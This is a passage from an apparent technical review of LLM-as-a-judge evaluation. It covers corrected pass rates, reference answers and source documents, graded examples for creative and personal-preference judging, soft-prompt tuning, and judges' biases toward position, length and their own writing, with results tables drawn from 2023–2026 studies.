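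Sometimes a developer needs only the overall pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often the judge passes good texts and how often it passes bad ones, then corrects the pass rate with these estimates. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good texts, 30% of bad ones, and 66% of all texts. The true share of good texts is then (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. This correction removes the effect of a lenient threshold on the pass rate without any examples in the prompt, but it does not change the individual verdicts.

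The corrected total is only as certain as the estimated rates. In one case in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a judge scored responses to 1,000 prompts, and 50 of them also had trusted labels. About 90% of the uncertainty in the result came from the correction, so collecting more labels would have reduced the uncertainty far more than having the judge score more responses.

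## Judging factual accuracy without an answer key

A correction fitted to human grades can shift a judge's scores, but it can't tell the judge whether the council approved £40 million or £45 million. There is a simple argument that demonstrations can't either:

1. To grade the accuracy of an answer reliably, a judge needs information that separates right answers to that question from wrong ones.
2. Without a reference, a source document or a search tool, the judge must remember this information from its training or work it out.
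3. Demonstrations about other questions don't contain it.
4. Adding more demonstrations therefore won't help where the judge lacks the information.

Demonstrations can raise a judge's overall accuracy without giving it any knowledge of the questions. Suppose a judge has the knowledge to grade answers to 60% of the questions, and grades those perfectly. It passes every answer to the other 40%, although 70% of those answers are wrong, so its overall accuracy is 72%. If demonstrations lead it to fail every answer it can't check, its accuracy rises to 88%. Its kappa on the unfamiliar 40% is zero in both cases, because it gives all those answers the same grade. A fair test has to score those questions separately.

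### Questions the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with references instead of demonstrations. They started with the 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4, and found 15 of those answers wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error and got 0 instead of 3, so a judge that trusted this reference would fail every correct answer.

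The researchers corrected these references and worked with finance professionals to write 160 new business and finance questions and their answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses. After the researchers dropped responses without a clear majority label, 1,036 remained. Five of the models then acted as judges, each grading a response five times and taking the majority verdict.

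The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives kappa with the human labels.

| Judge | Right: no reference | Right: human reference | Wrong: no reference | Wrong: own answer as reference | Wrong: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
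| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The judges barely agreed with people on questions they themselves had got wrong, unless they had a human reference. Lopsided labels can't explain these low kappas, since a human reference raised them to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same questions. The problem is hard to see in GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference, which was 0.47 because GPT-4o could answer most of the questions.

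Knowing the answer isn't always enough, however. Yi graded poorly even on questions it had answered correctly.

The paper's best-known finding is that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with references written by a model. Over all questions, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 when given human-written references, while the much larger GPT-4o had 0.52 when given its own answers as references. But when the judges had to pick the correct response from a pair, the two were about equal on F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms (0.85 for Qwen and 0.86 for GPT-4o).

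The human graders saw the same references and were told to follow them even if they spotted a mistake, so any error in a reference would make a judge that used it agree more with the graders. One sample reference in the paper gives a ratio as 33.24% when the correct figure is 33.26%, but this error is harmless because the graders ignored rounding differences. The researchers also had each new reference checked at least twice. Reference errors are unlikely to explain a rise as large as Phi-4's, from 0.03 to 0.56.

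### When checking is easier than answering

A judge can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, if two corners of a triangle, (0, 0) and (3, 3), lie on the line y = x and the third doesn't, a judge can reject an area of 0 without calculating the correct area. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. It takes some searching to find a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 29, but checking 25 takes only one multiplication and one division.

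This works only when there is some way to test an answer to the problem. If a judge doesn't know when a bridge opened, checking "1932" is no easier for it than supplying the year. Even for the triangle, ruling out 0 doesn't show whether the area is 3 or 4.

Without a reference, the judges in the table agreed little with people on the questions the judges themselves had got wrong, with a kappa of at most 0.18. They would have agreed fairly well if checking were usually much easier than answering, especially since many of these questions involved calculations, which should be easier to check than isolated facts. Some of even this agreement may have come from answering rather than checking. Each model had answered each question only once, but it reasoned through the question again in each of its five gradings and may have reached the right answer then.

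All these judges date from 2024 or earlier. A current model could probably answer most of the questions, and so grade the answers well without help. It would have the same difficulty with the questions it gets wrong, which are often the ones a developer most wants to test.

### References for open-ended requests

Many requests have no single correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references also help models judge responses to these requests. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged which response was better in 1,385 pairs from five collections. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and the prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and compare each response with it.

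| Measure, averaged over the eleven judges | No reference | One reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | 76.61% | 81.37% |
| Accuracy against human preferences | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The first row shows how often the judges agreed with each other, which could rise even if they were all copying a mistake in the reference. In one collection, where the worse response is written to look attractive, a reference raised agreement between judges by 2 points but accuracy by 7.

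Adding more references raised accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% with the best single source of references to 82.2% with a majority vote over three gradings, each using a different model's reference, and 82.3% with five. Part of this gain may come from combining gradings rather than from the extra references.

Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 85.6% to 85.9%. This fits the idea that references supply knowledge the judge lacks. But Qwen 2.5 7B gained 2.5 points from GPT-4o's references and almost as much, 2.1 points, from those of Tulu 2 7B, an older model of similar size that probably knew little that Qwen didn't. In these tasks, references may therefore also help by serving as examples of good responses.

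The instructions for using a reference also matter. When Shi and colleagues added GPT-4o's references to an older prompt that said little about how to use them, accuracy rose only from 72.3% to 74.0%. With the judges' own answers as references, the same prompt reached 73.3%. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, a prompt with a reference matched human grades at least as well as a plain prompt, but a prompt that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning matched them less well than the plain prompt.

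Stronger judges may need better references. In the collection with misleadingly attractive responses, an expert rewrote 23 of the 319 references without seeing the responses, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the collection rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. However, the researchers had chosen those 23 cases because GPT-4o had misjudged them, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen. The similar gains for GPT-4.1 and two open models are somewhat better evidence.

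### What demonstrations could add

Graded examples about other questions almost never contain a specific fact needed to judge the current answer, but they may contain a method. One of the finance questions concerns a company that leases telephones for two years and pays $21,000 in three uneven instalments. An accounting rule allows the company to spread the cost evenly, so the expense for the first nine months is $7,875, however much it has paid by then. A graded example about a different lease could supply this rule to a judge that lacked it. Examples chosen on the same topic as the question may therefore add useful knowledge, whereas randomly chosen ones rarely would. Writing the rule into the instructions would have the same effect.

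A control in an earlier version of *No Free Labels* comes closest to testing this point. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a reference from another question. Kappa was 0.50 with the unrelated reference and 0.46 with none, a difference well within the margin of error. Where the judge had answered the question wrong, kappa was 0.09 with the unrelated reference and 0.22 with none. So correct material about another question did not make up for missing knowledge. However, an unrelated reference differs from a demonstration because it has no grade, and the prompt presented it as the correct answer to the question at hand, which may have confused the judge.

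Two earlier results also fit the argument. An example from an unrelated subject helped GPT-5.4 about as much as one from the same subject, while Alloula and colleagues' safety judges improved when the prompt explained slang or events in the requests they were judging.

None of the studies described here varied both whether judges saw a reference answer and how many examples they were given. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, always gave their judges the correct answer, without examples. They wanted a method that would suit many tasks, and cited earlier research in which examples had not significantly improved judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the examples for right/wrong verdicts but always supplied the verified answer. The conclusion that examples can't replace missing knowledge therefore rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

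A direct test would have a judge grade the same answers with 0, 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations, both with and without a reference. If demonstrations can't replace knowledge the judge lacks, kappa without a reference should stay low on questions the judge can't answer, however many demonstrations the prompt contains. A clear rise in kappa as demonstrations on unrelated topics are added would be evidence against this.

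### Giving the judge a source document

Giving the judge a source document changes the task from checking whether the text is accurate to checking whether it agrees with the source. This doesn't require prior knowledge of the facts, but the judge will miss any mistake that the text copies from the source.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the same judges with and without the source. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system being tested retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that saw only this reply graded it three times and found nothing wrong. With the passages in the prompt, the judge flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

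On a large collection of texts with human labels, three judges had a balanced accuracy of between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good items that it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest judge with the source did better than the most expensive one without it.

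The labels record whether the source supports a claim, so a true statement that the source doesn't contain counts as an error. Because a judge needs the source to identify such errors, these scores don't measure its factual knowledge.

A reference summary can be a poor substitute for the source article. When the judge checked news summaries with a correct reference summary but no article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 when it had neither. Giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that were justified), but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This is probably because a summary leaves out most of its article, so a well-supported claim can look invented if the reference doesn't mention it. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, references raised accuracy on summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%, but those judges were choosing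 the better of two summaries rather than looking for unsupported claims.

The judge rarely needed the whole source to find errors. Given only the most relevant 11% of the text, it found 98% as many as it did with the full text. Mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with a plausible but wrong document was worse, increasing the number of errors it falsely reported from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

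Kumar and colleagues at Hosho wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, only 32 met their numerical targets, though 50 were right about the direction of the effect. The measured effects are therefore more reliable than the theory behind the predictions.

One experiment separated the effects of different parts of the prompt. Including the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, raising the share found by 32 percentage points. Stating the requirements for an answer reduced false complaints the most, by 3.6 per error-free answer. Demonstrations also convey requirements, so they would probably reduce false complaints more than they would help a judge find errors that only the source reveals.

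## Examples in judging creativity and personal preference

Whether a poem is moving depends on how people react to it, so no answer key or source document can settle the question. If graded examples help most when the standard depends on what the graders want, they should be especially useful here. The few experiments on creative writing and personal preference only partly support this.

### Grading creative writing

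Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models as judges on 200 short Persian literary texts about themes such as longing and despair. People wrote half of the texts, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five graduate students graded every text from 1 to 3 on six criteria, and the models did the same using a written description of each grade.

In most pilot tests with several models, adding human-graded examples to the prompt lowered the correlation with human grades. To save money, the researchers continued only with GPT-4.1, which had done best with examples. As examples, they gave it texts with the highest human grades, texts with the lowest, or a mixture of high, medium and low. The mixture worked best, and the table shows its results.

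| Criterion | No examples, average of seven models | Mixed examples, GPT-4.1 | Reliability of the human average | Limit for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Elaboration (concrete detail) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Overall creativity | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
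| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The first two columns give Spearman correlations with the average human grade. The last is the square root of the reliability, following Uto's formula.

Modarres and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's scores stayed largely unchanged when they added examples, and in several cases agreed less well with people's scores. Even this result makes examples look more useful than they typically were, since it comes from the best of several models and the best of three sets of examples. GPT-4.1 with examples did better than the average model without them on five of the six criteria, but this doesn't show that examples helped, because GPT-4.1 may be better than the average model even without them.

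Small changes to the prompt can change how a model ranks the texts, even when the prompt contains no examples. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for elaboration had a correlation of only 0.36 with its original scores. Adding an example could have a similar effect just by changing the prompt. Counting the distinct words in a text, excluding very common ones, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the human grades for elaboration, higher than GPT-4.1 reached with examples.

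Examples seem to have worked better in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where judges rated stories from 1 to 5 for authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and the emotion they provoke. The researchers set aside a fifth of their 97 human-rated stories as a pool of examples. They clustered the pool by the stories' ratings on the five qualities and used the clusters to pick examples that represented the range of ratings.

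Llama 3.1 70B's scores had an average correlation with human ratings of the remaining stories of 0.573 with five examples, 0.606 with seven, and 0.578 with ten. A correlation of this size on about 78 stories has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so these differences are weak evidence about the best number of examples. The researchers chose the best combination of model and prompt for each quality, which raised the average to 0.644. An earlier study had reached about 0.51 with GPT-4o and no examples.

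The examples may not account for all of that 0.13 gain. The models were different, and the researchers picked the best combinations using the same stories on which they calculated the 0.644, a figure they acknowledge is probably optimistic. They did not run the new judges without examples.

The judge then did badly on new stories. The researchers made 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was by a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other was by a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students chose the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of their votes. The judge chose it in 59 of the 60 pairs, based on its average scores for the two stories.

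Differences in taste could explain part of this gap. If GPT-5's story were slightly better in every pair, a perfect judge would always choose it, while readers with varied tastes would choose it only somewhat more than half the time. Readers favoured GPT-5 in about 61% of votes. But they chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3 in only 43% of votes, while the judge chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. In one of those 19, all seven readers had preferred DeepSeek-V3's story.

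The examples came from a collection of stories written by people and by models from 2023, and many of the stories were weak. The examples may have taught the judge to tell bad stories from good ones, which helps little when both stories are competent. Every version of the judge had five to ten examples in its prompt, so the results can't show whether the examples caused its one-sided choices or only failed to prevent them.

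### Predicting one person's judgement

A judge can also try to predict how a particular person will react. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports for a specific user. It infers a profile from papers the user has chosen, suggests ways to tailor the report, and writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer science researchers used the tool with their own questions and were satisfied with 73% of its profile statements, suggestions and tailored passages.

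The researchers sorted the complaints by type and tested judges on the nine most common, such as suggestions that were too narrow and reports that were too vague. For every output a user disliked, they added two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Four judges received a definition of the complaint, six examples and the information the user had seen, and predicted whether the user was satisfied.

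Always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and guessing at random would be right half the time. None of the judges did significantly better than two-thirds on any type of complaint. Changing the number of examples to three (one, according to a chart's caption) or to zero didn't get the judges past that baseline. Removing the definitions didn't help either.

This baseline is hard to beat, however. A judge that recognised 60% of the disliked outputs and 65% of the liked ones would have learned something about the user, but its accuracy would be only 63%, below the two-thirds baseline. The samples were also small. With 50 outputs, a judge would have to get at least 40 right to beat two-thirds at the usual 5% significance level, and more after the correction for multiple tests that Balepur and colleagues applied. The judges were too unreliable to replace the users, but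 they may have done better than random guessing.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, used examples from the person whose judgement they wanted to predict. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of chatbot responses and choose the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task, or declare no preference. For each task, 21 annotators judged 100 pairs each. The researchers drew examples from 40 of each annotator's pairs and tested four judges on the other 60. Each judge first predicted whether the annotator had a preference and, if so, then predicted which response they preferred.

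The table compares a person's own examples with another annotator's. It averages over the four judges and over examples with and without information about how the person decided.

| Examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: another person's | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: another person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
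| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. Without examples, and on a slightly larger set of pairs, the judges averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Most of the gain came with the first four examples, much as in *AltRA-Test*.

He et al. argue that the advantage of using a person's own examples grows as more examples are added, as one would expect if the judge were learning that person's taste. It did grow for harmlessness, but for helpfulness it was already four points with one example and stayed between four and five. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from a special rule for two annotators who almost always had a preference. For them, the judge skipped the first step and could never answer "no preference".

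The best results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included the person's reasons. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. This was one of 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. After correction for that many comparisons, only three combinations were significantly better on harmlessness than the same model without examples, and none were significantly better on helpfulness.

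The much simpler method of always predicting a person's most frequent answer did about as well as the average combination. It was right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, compared with 48% and 51% for the judges with examples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Much of the improvement on harmlessness may also have come from the judges answering "no preference" more often. People had no preference in 44% of the harmlessness pairs, but the judges gave that answer at most 2% of the time without examples and 10% to 20% of the time with them. The researchers balanced the examples between "preference" and "no preference" wherever they could, so the judges couldn't infer from the mix how often a particular person had no preference. A person's own examples must therefore have helped more than another person's mostly for some other reason, such as showing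 which pairs left that person undecided.

### Why the gains were small

Human disagreement limits what any judge can achieve, but it doesn't explain all the weak results. In the Persian texts, the average human grades for originality and attractiveness were equally reliable, but the models' average correlation with them was 0.40 for originality and 0.07 for attractiveness. The models evidently missed something about attractiveness that the readers agreed on.

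Disagreement between annotators explains more of the judges' errors when the task is to predict preferences between chatbot responses. When at least two of the three annotators who judged a pair of responses agreed, 20.2% of individual answers on harmlessness and 23.3% on helpfulness differed from the majority. Each of these answers disagreed with both of the others, so any two annotators agreed about 60% of the time on harmlessness (1 − 2 × 0.202) and 53% on helpfulness. On the same pairs of responses, the judges with examples correctly predicted an individual annotator's answer 49% of the time on harmlessness and 53% on helpfulness. They did about as well as another annotator would have on helpfulness, but clearly worse on harmlessness.

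A judge might still do better than a second annotator, because it has seen the person's earlier choices. How much better depends on how consistent each person is, and neither He and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues asked people to judge the same items again.

The weak results on creative writing can't be explained by examples from many people averaging out individual tastes, because the judges had to predict an average grade and the examples came from the same group of graders. Averaging could matter when predicting one person's preferences. In the chatbot experiment, examples from one other annotator were less useful than the person's own, but the experiment didn't test a mixture from several people, so it doesn't show how much is lost by mixing.

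A third possibility is that a few examples can't show what people mean by an attractive sentence or a helpful answer. Going from four to eight examples hardly improved the predictions. After choosing, the annotators had also watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. Adding these explanations to the examples raised accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, a statistically significant gain, and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness, which could be chance. Adding a log of their clicks and scrolling instead of the explanations lowered accuracy on both.

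So the choices alone had left out useful information, at least for helpfulness. Annotators took about one minute to choose from each pair and another five to explain the choice. Eight examples with reasons therefore take about as long to produce as 50 without, and nobody has tested whether 50 choices alone would work as well.

The Persian experiment did not test the explanation that a few cases are too few, because Modarres and colleagues did not compare different numbers of examples. They also do not say how many they used. The MyScholarQA results with six examples, fewer or none fit this explanation, but they would also fit if users' reactions depended on things that neither their papers nor the examples revealed. For instance, some users rejected suggestions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out.

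### Learning from thousands of labels

If a few examples are too few, a developer can train on many more. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, used 9,615 human-graded chatbot responses to train a "soft prompt" for each judge and criterion. A model converts every piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of such lists, here 32 of them, placed in front of the ordinary prompt. They don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them to reduce

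L(P) = −Σ log p(y | x, P)

where x is the written prompt with the response to be graded, y is the human grade, and P is the soft prompt. The loss falls as the judge gives the human grades higher probabilities. The model itself stays unchanged, as it does with examples.

Four small open models graded responses from shopping chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Three annotators rated personalisation by how well a response fitted a fictional customer's profile, so it doesn't measure whether real customers liked the response. On 1,941 further responses, soft prompts raised Krippendorff's alpha for every model on every criterion. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, alpha for toxicity rose from −0.75 to 0.74. Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people better than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three criteria, although those two had only a short written guide to the scale.

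The worst starting scores came partly from models misusing the scale. Qwen 3.5 0.8B gave mostly 1s and 2s for toxicity, where 5 means harmless and most human grades were 4s and 5s. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have applied the scale partly in reverse, since reversing its grades raised alpha from −0.54 to 0.39. Replacing the short guide with the annotators' full guidelines raised Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha for toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training or examples.

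The soft prompts nevertheless beat the full guidelines for every model and criterion. Janusko and colleagues attribute much of the gain to score calibration, but the soft prompts seem to have conveyed part of the grading standard as well. Qwen 3.5 9B did at least as well with the soft prompt alone as with the written guide included. Its soft prompt for toxicity also worked on a separate collection of texts, where alpha reached 0.62.

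The researchers did not test graded examples, so their results don't show how many, if any, would work as well as a soft prompt. Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not give to users of their hosted models. A developer who switches to another model would normally have to train a new soft prompt, but could reuse the same graded examples in any model's prompt.

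## Biases towards position, length and a model's own writing

A judge can also respond to things the graders would want it to ignore, such as which answer comes first, how long an answer is or which model wrote it. Graded examples might correct such a bias by including cases where the second answer, the shorter answer or another model's answer wins. The main evidence for position is a 2023 test of three models, and no published study seems to have tried this approach for length or self-preference.

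### How researchers detect each bias

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines twelve biases and tests most of them by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers test for this by swapping the two answers and asking the model again. Length bias, which Ye and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. To detect it, researchers lengthen an answer without adding content.

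Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to measure because the judge may be the better writer. Suppose people give the judge's texts an average of 4.0 and other models' texts 3.0, while the judge gives them 4.6 and 3.3. The judge's grades differ by 1.3 points and people's by 1 point, so the self-preference is 0.3 points. The judge also overrates other models' texts by 0.3 points, which is general leniency. Examples that lowered all its grades by 0.3 would bring them closer to people's grades without reducing the self-preference.

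*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for text quality by subtracting trusted judgments of the same texts from the judge's scores for its own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression that also accounts for systematic differences between judges, such as in how lenient they are.

Position bias in this sense occurs only when a judge compares texts. Length bias and self-preference can also affect the score of a single text. Ye and colleagues tested ten of the biases they studied, including position and length, by having judges compare texts, and tested self-preference by having judges score texts one at a time.

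Ahmad and colleagues point out that label bias comes from the demonstrations in the judge's prompt, whereas these three biases come from the texts it is judging. In a comparison, however, label bias can also produce position bias, because the label "A" refers to the answer that comes first. If most demonstrations end with "A", the judge may favour that answer.

### Three examples and the order of the answers

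In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. Three judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, first without examples and then with three examples. GPT-4 had written the judgments in the examples, which were one win for answer A, one win for answer B and one tie.

| Judge | Examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
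|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The rows don't quite add up to 100% because some replies were in the wrong format.

The examples made all three judges more consistent, although only Claude-v1's gain is too large to be chance. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on ten more of the 80 pairs, and GPT-3.5 on seven more. GPT-3.5's bias changed mainly in direction. Without examples, it had favoured the first answer in half of the pairs and the second in only one, but with examples it favoured the second more often than the first. The order of the answers still decided 45% of its verdicts, down from 51%.

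The order of the examples might explain this reversal. The paper lists them as a win for A, a win for B and a tie. If the prompt used that order, recency bias may have given the win for B more weight than the win for A. Zheng and colleagues did not test other orders.

Changing the prompt's wording without adding examples had effects of a similar size. Swapping the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" raised Claude-v1's consistency from 23.8% to 56.2%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the name. Asking for two scores instead of a winner raised GPT-3.5's consistency to 55.0%, the same level as with examples, but lowered GPT-4's to 51.2%.

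The pairs in this test were also unusually hard to tell apart, since one model had written both answers. When GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts were the same in both orders. A tie was probably the best verdict for many of the near-equal pairs, and the third example may have led the judges to declare more ties. That would make the judges more consistent on these pairs but no better at picking the stronger answer in other pairs.

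GPT-4's agreement with human preferences fits this explanation. Zheng and colleagues reported that it was about as high with the examples as without them, but they gave no figure. They also warned that the examples might introduce new biases, and they used the prompt without examples in their remaining experiments, partly because the longer prompt cost four times as much.

Judging each pair in both orders costs only twice as much. If the two verdicts conflict, the developer records a tie, so order alone can't decide the winner. Soumik (2026) found that this method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from the extra ties, because the human labels include ties too.

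### Position and length bias in newer judges

Norman et al. and Soumik both tested the five judges in this table. The position column shows how far the first answer's win rate was from one half. The next column shows the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict. The last column shows how often the judge chose a padded answer minus how often it chose the original.

| Judge | Position bias (Norman) | Length correlation (Norman) | Preference for padding (Soumik) |
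|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Across Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. It was 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4, so at least one recent model still had it. This measure can understate the problem because preferences for the first answer cancel out preferences for the second. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4's verdict in the 2023 test still depended on the order of the answers in 22.5% of pairs, but its position bias on this scale would be only about 0.01.

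Soumik found hardly any position bias in the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but he tested them on two identical answers, which are easy to grade as a tie. Norman and colleagues used real answers that differed.

The two studies measure different things, so their length results can both be right. In Soumik's 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and added nothing, so little except length could decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which the answers also differ in quality. Their near-zero correlation doesn't control for whether the longer answers were better, and it is compatible with a strong preference for padding if length rarely decides between answers of unequal quality. With 50 pairs, the standard error of Soumik's scores is up to 0.14, so the small negative values for GPT-4o and Claude could easily be chance, unlike the values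 for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut one answer short. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. For Llama this proves little, since a judge biased towards long answers would do the same. But GPT-4o and Claude preferred longer answers when the extra length added content, and not when it was padding.

A harsher test of length bias pairs a short correct answer with a long wrong one. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave eight judges pairs of answers to school maths problems. They then cut the correct answer to the bare result, about two tokens long, and left the wrong answer with its 139 tokens of working. Averaged over the judges, 31.3% of verdicts changed from right to wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the correct answer only 22.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.0%. Shortening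 the correct answers also removed their working, so some of these errors may reflect a preference for answers that include working.

On the same test, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.0% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but 76.4% for Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B.

### Self-preference in newer judges

Estimates of self-preference vary widely. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They considered their data too limited to establish a bias. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and from 21% below to 56% above on a second dataset. Some models therefore seem to underrate their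 own work, but the comparison is with other models rather than people, and a judge that disagrees with the others about its own answer may be right.

A judge may also favour models from the same company or family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this with judges that never grade their own output, and cites earlier work that found this preference even when the judges followed a detailed grading guide. Using a different model from the same family as the judge therefore doesn't rule out the bias.

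### Warnings, self-criticism and demonstrations

Most attempts to remove these biases use instructions rather than examples. Yin and colleagues either warned the judge about a bias beforehand or asked it to criticise its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. The length columns show how often the judge chose the correct, shorter answer. The position columns show how often its verdict stayed the same when the two answers were swapped.

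| Judge | Length: plain prompt | Length: warning | Length: self-criticism | Position: plain prompt | Position: warning | Position: self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |

Warnings hardly affected length bias. Yang and colleagues found the same when they told Llama 3.1 70B to ignore length. Its accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 57.6%. They call this baseline "in-context learning", but its prompt contains written rules and no graded examples.

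Self-criticism worked better, especially for Gemma. However, the correct answer was always the shorter one, so a judge that had switched to preferring short answers would score 100%. Asking Claude to look for "any systematic bias", without mentioning length, raised its accuracy only to 94.8%. Naming length may have helped the judge find real mistakes or pushed it towards short answers in general. Testing pairs in which the longer answer is correct would distinguish these explanations.

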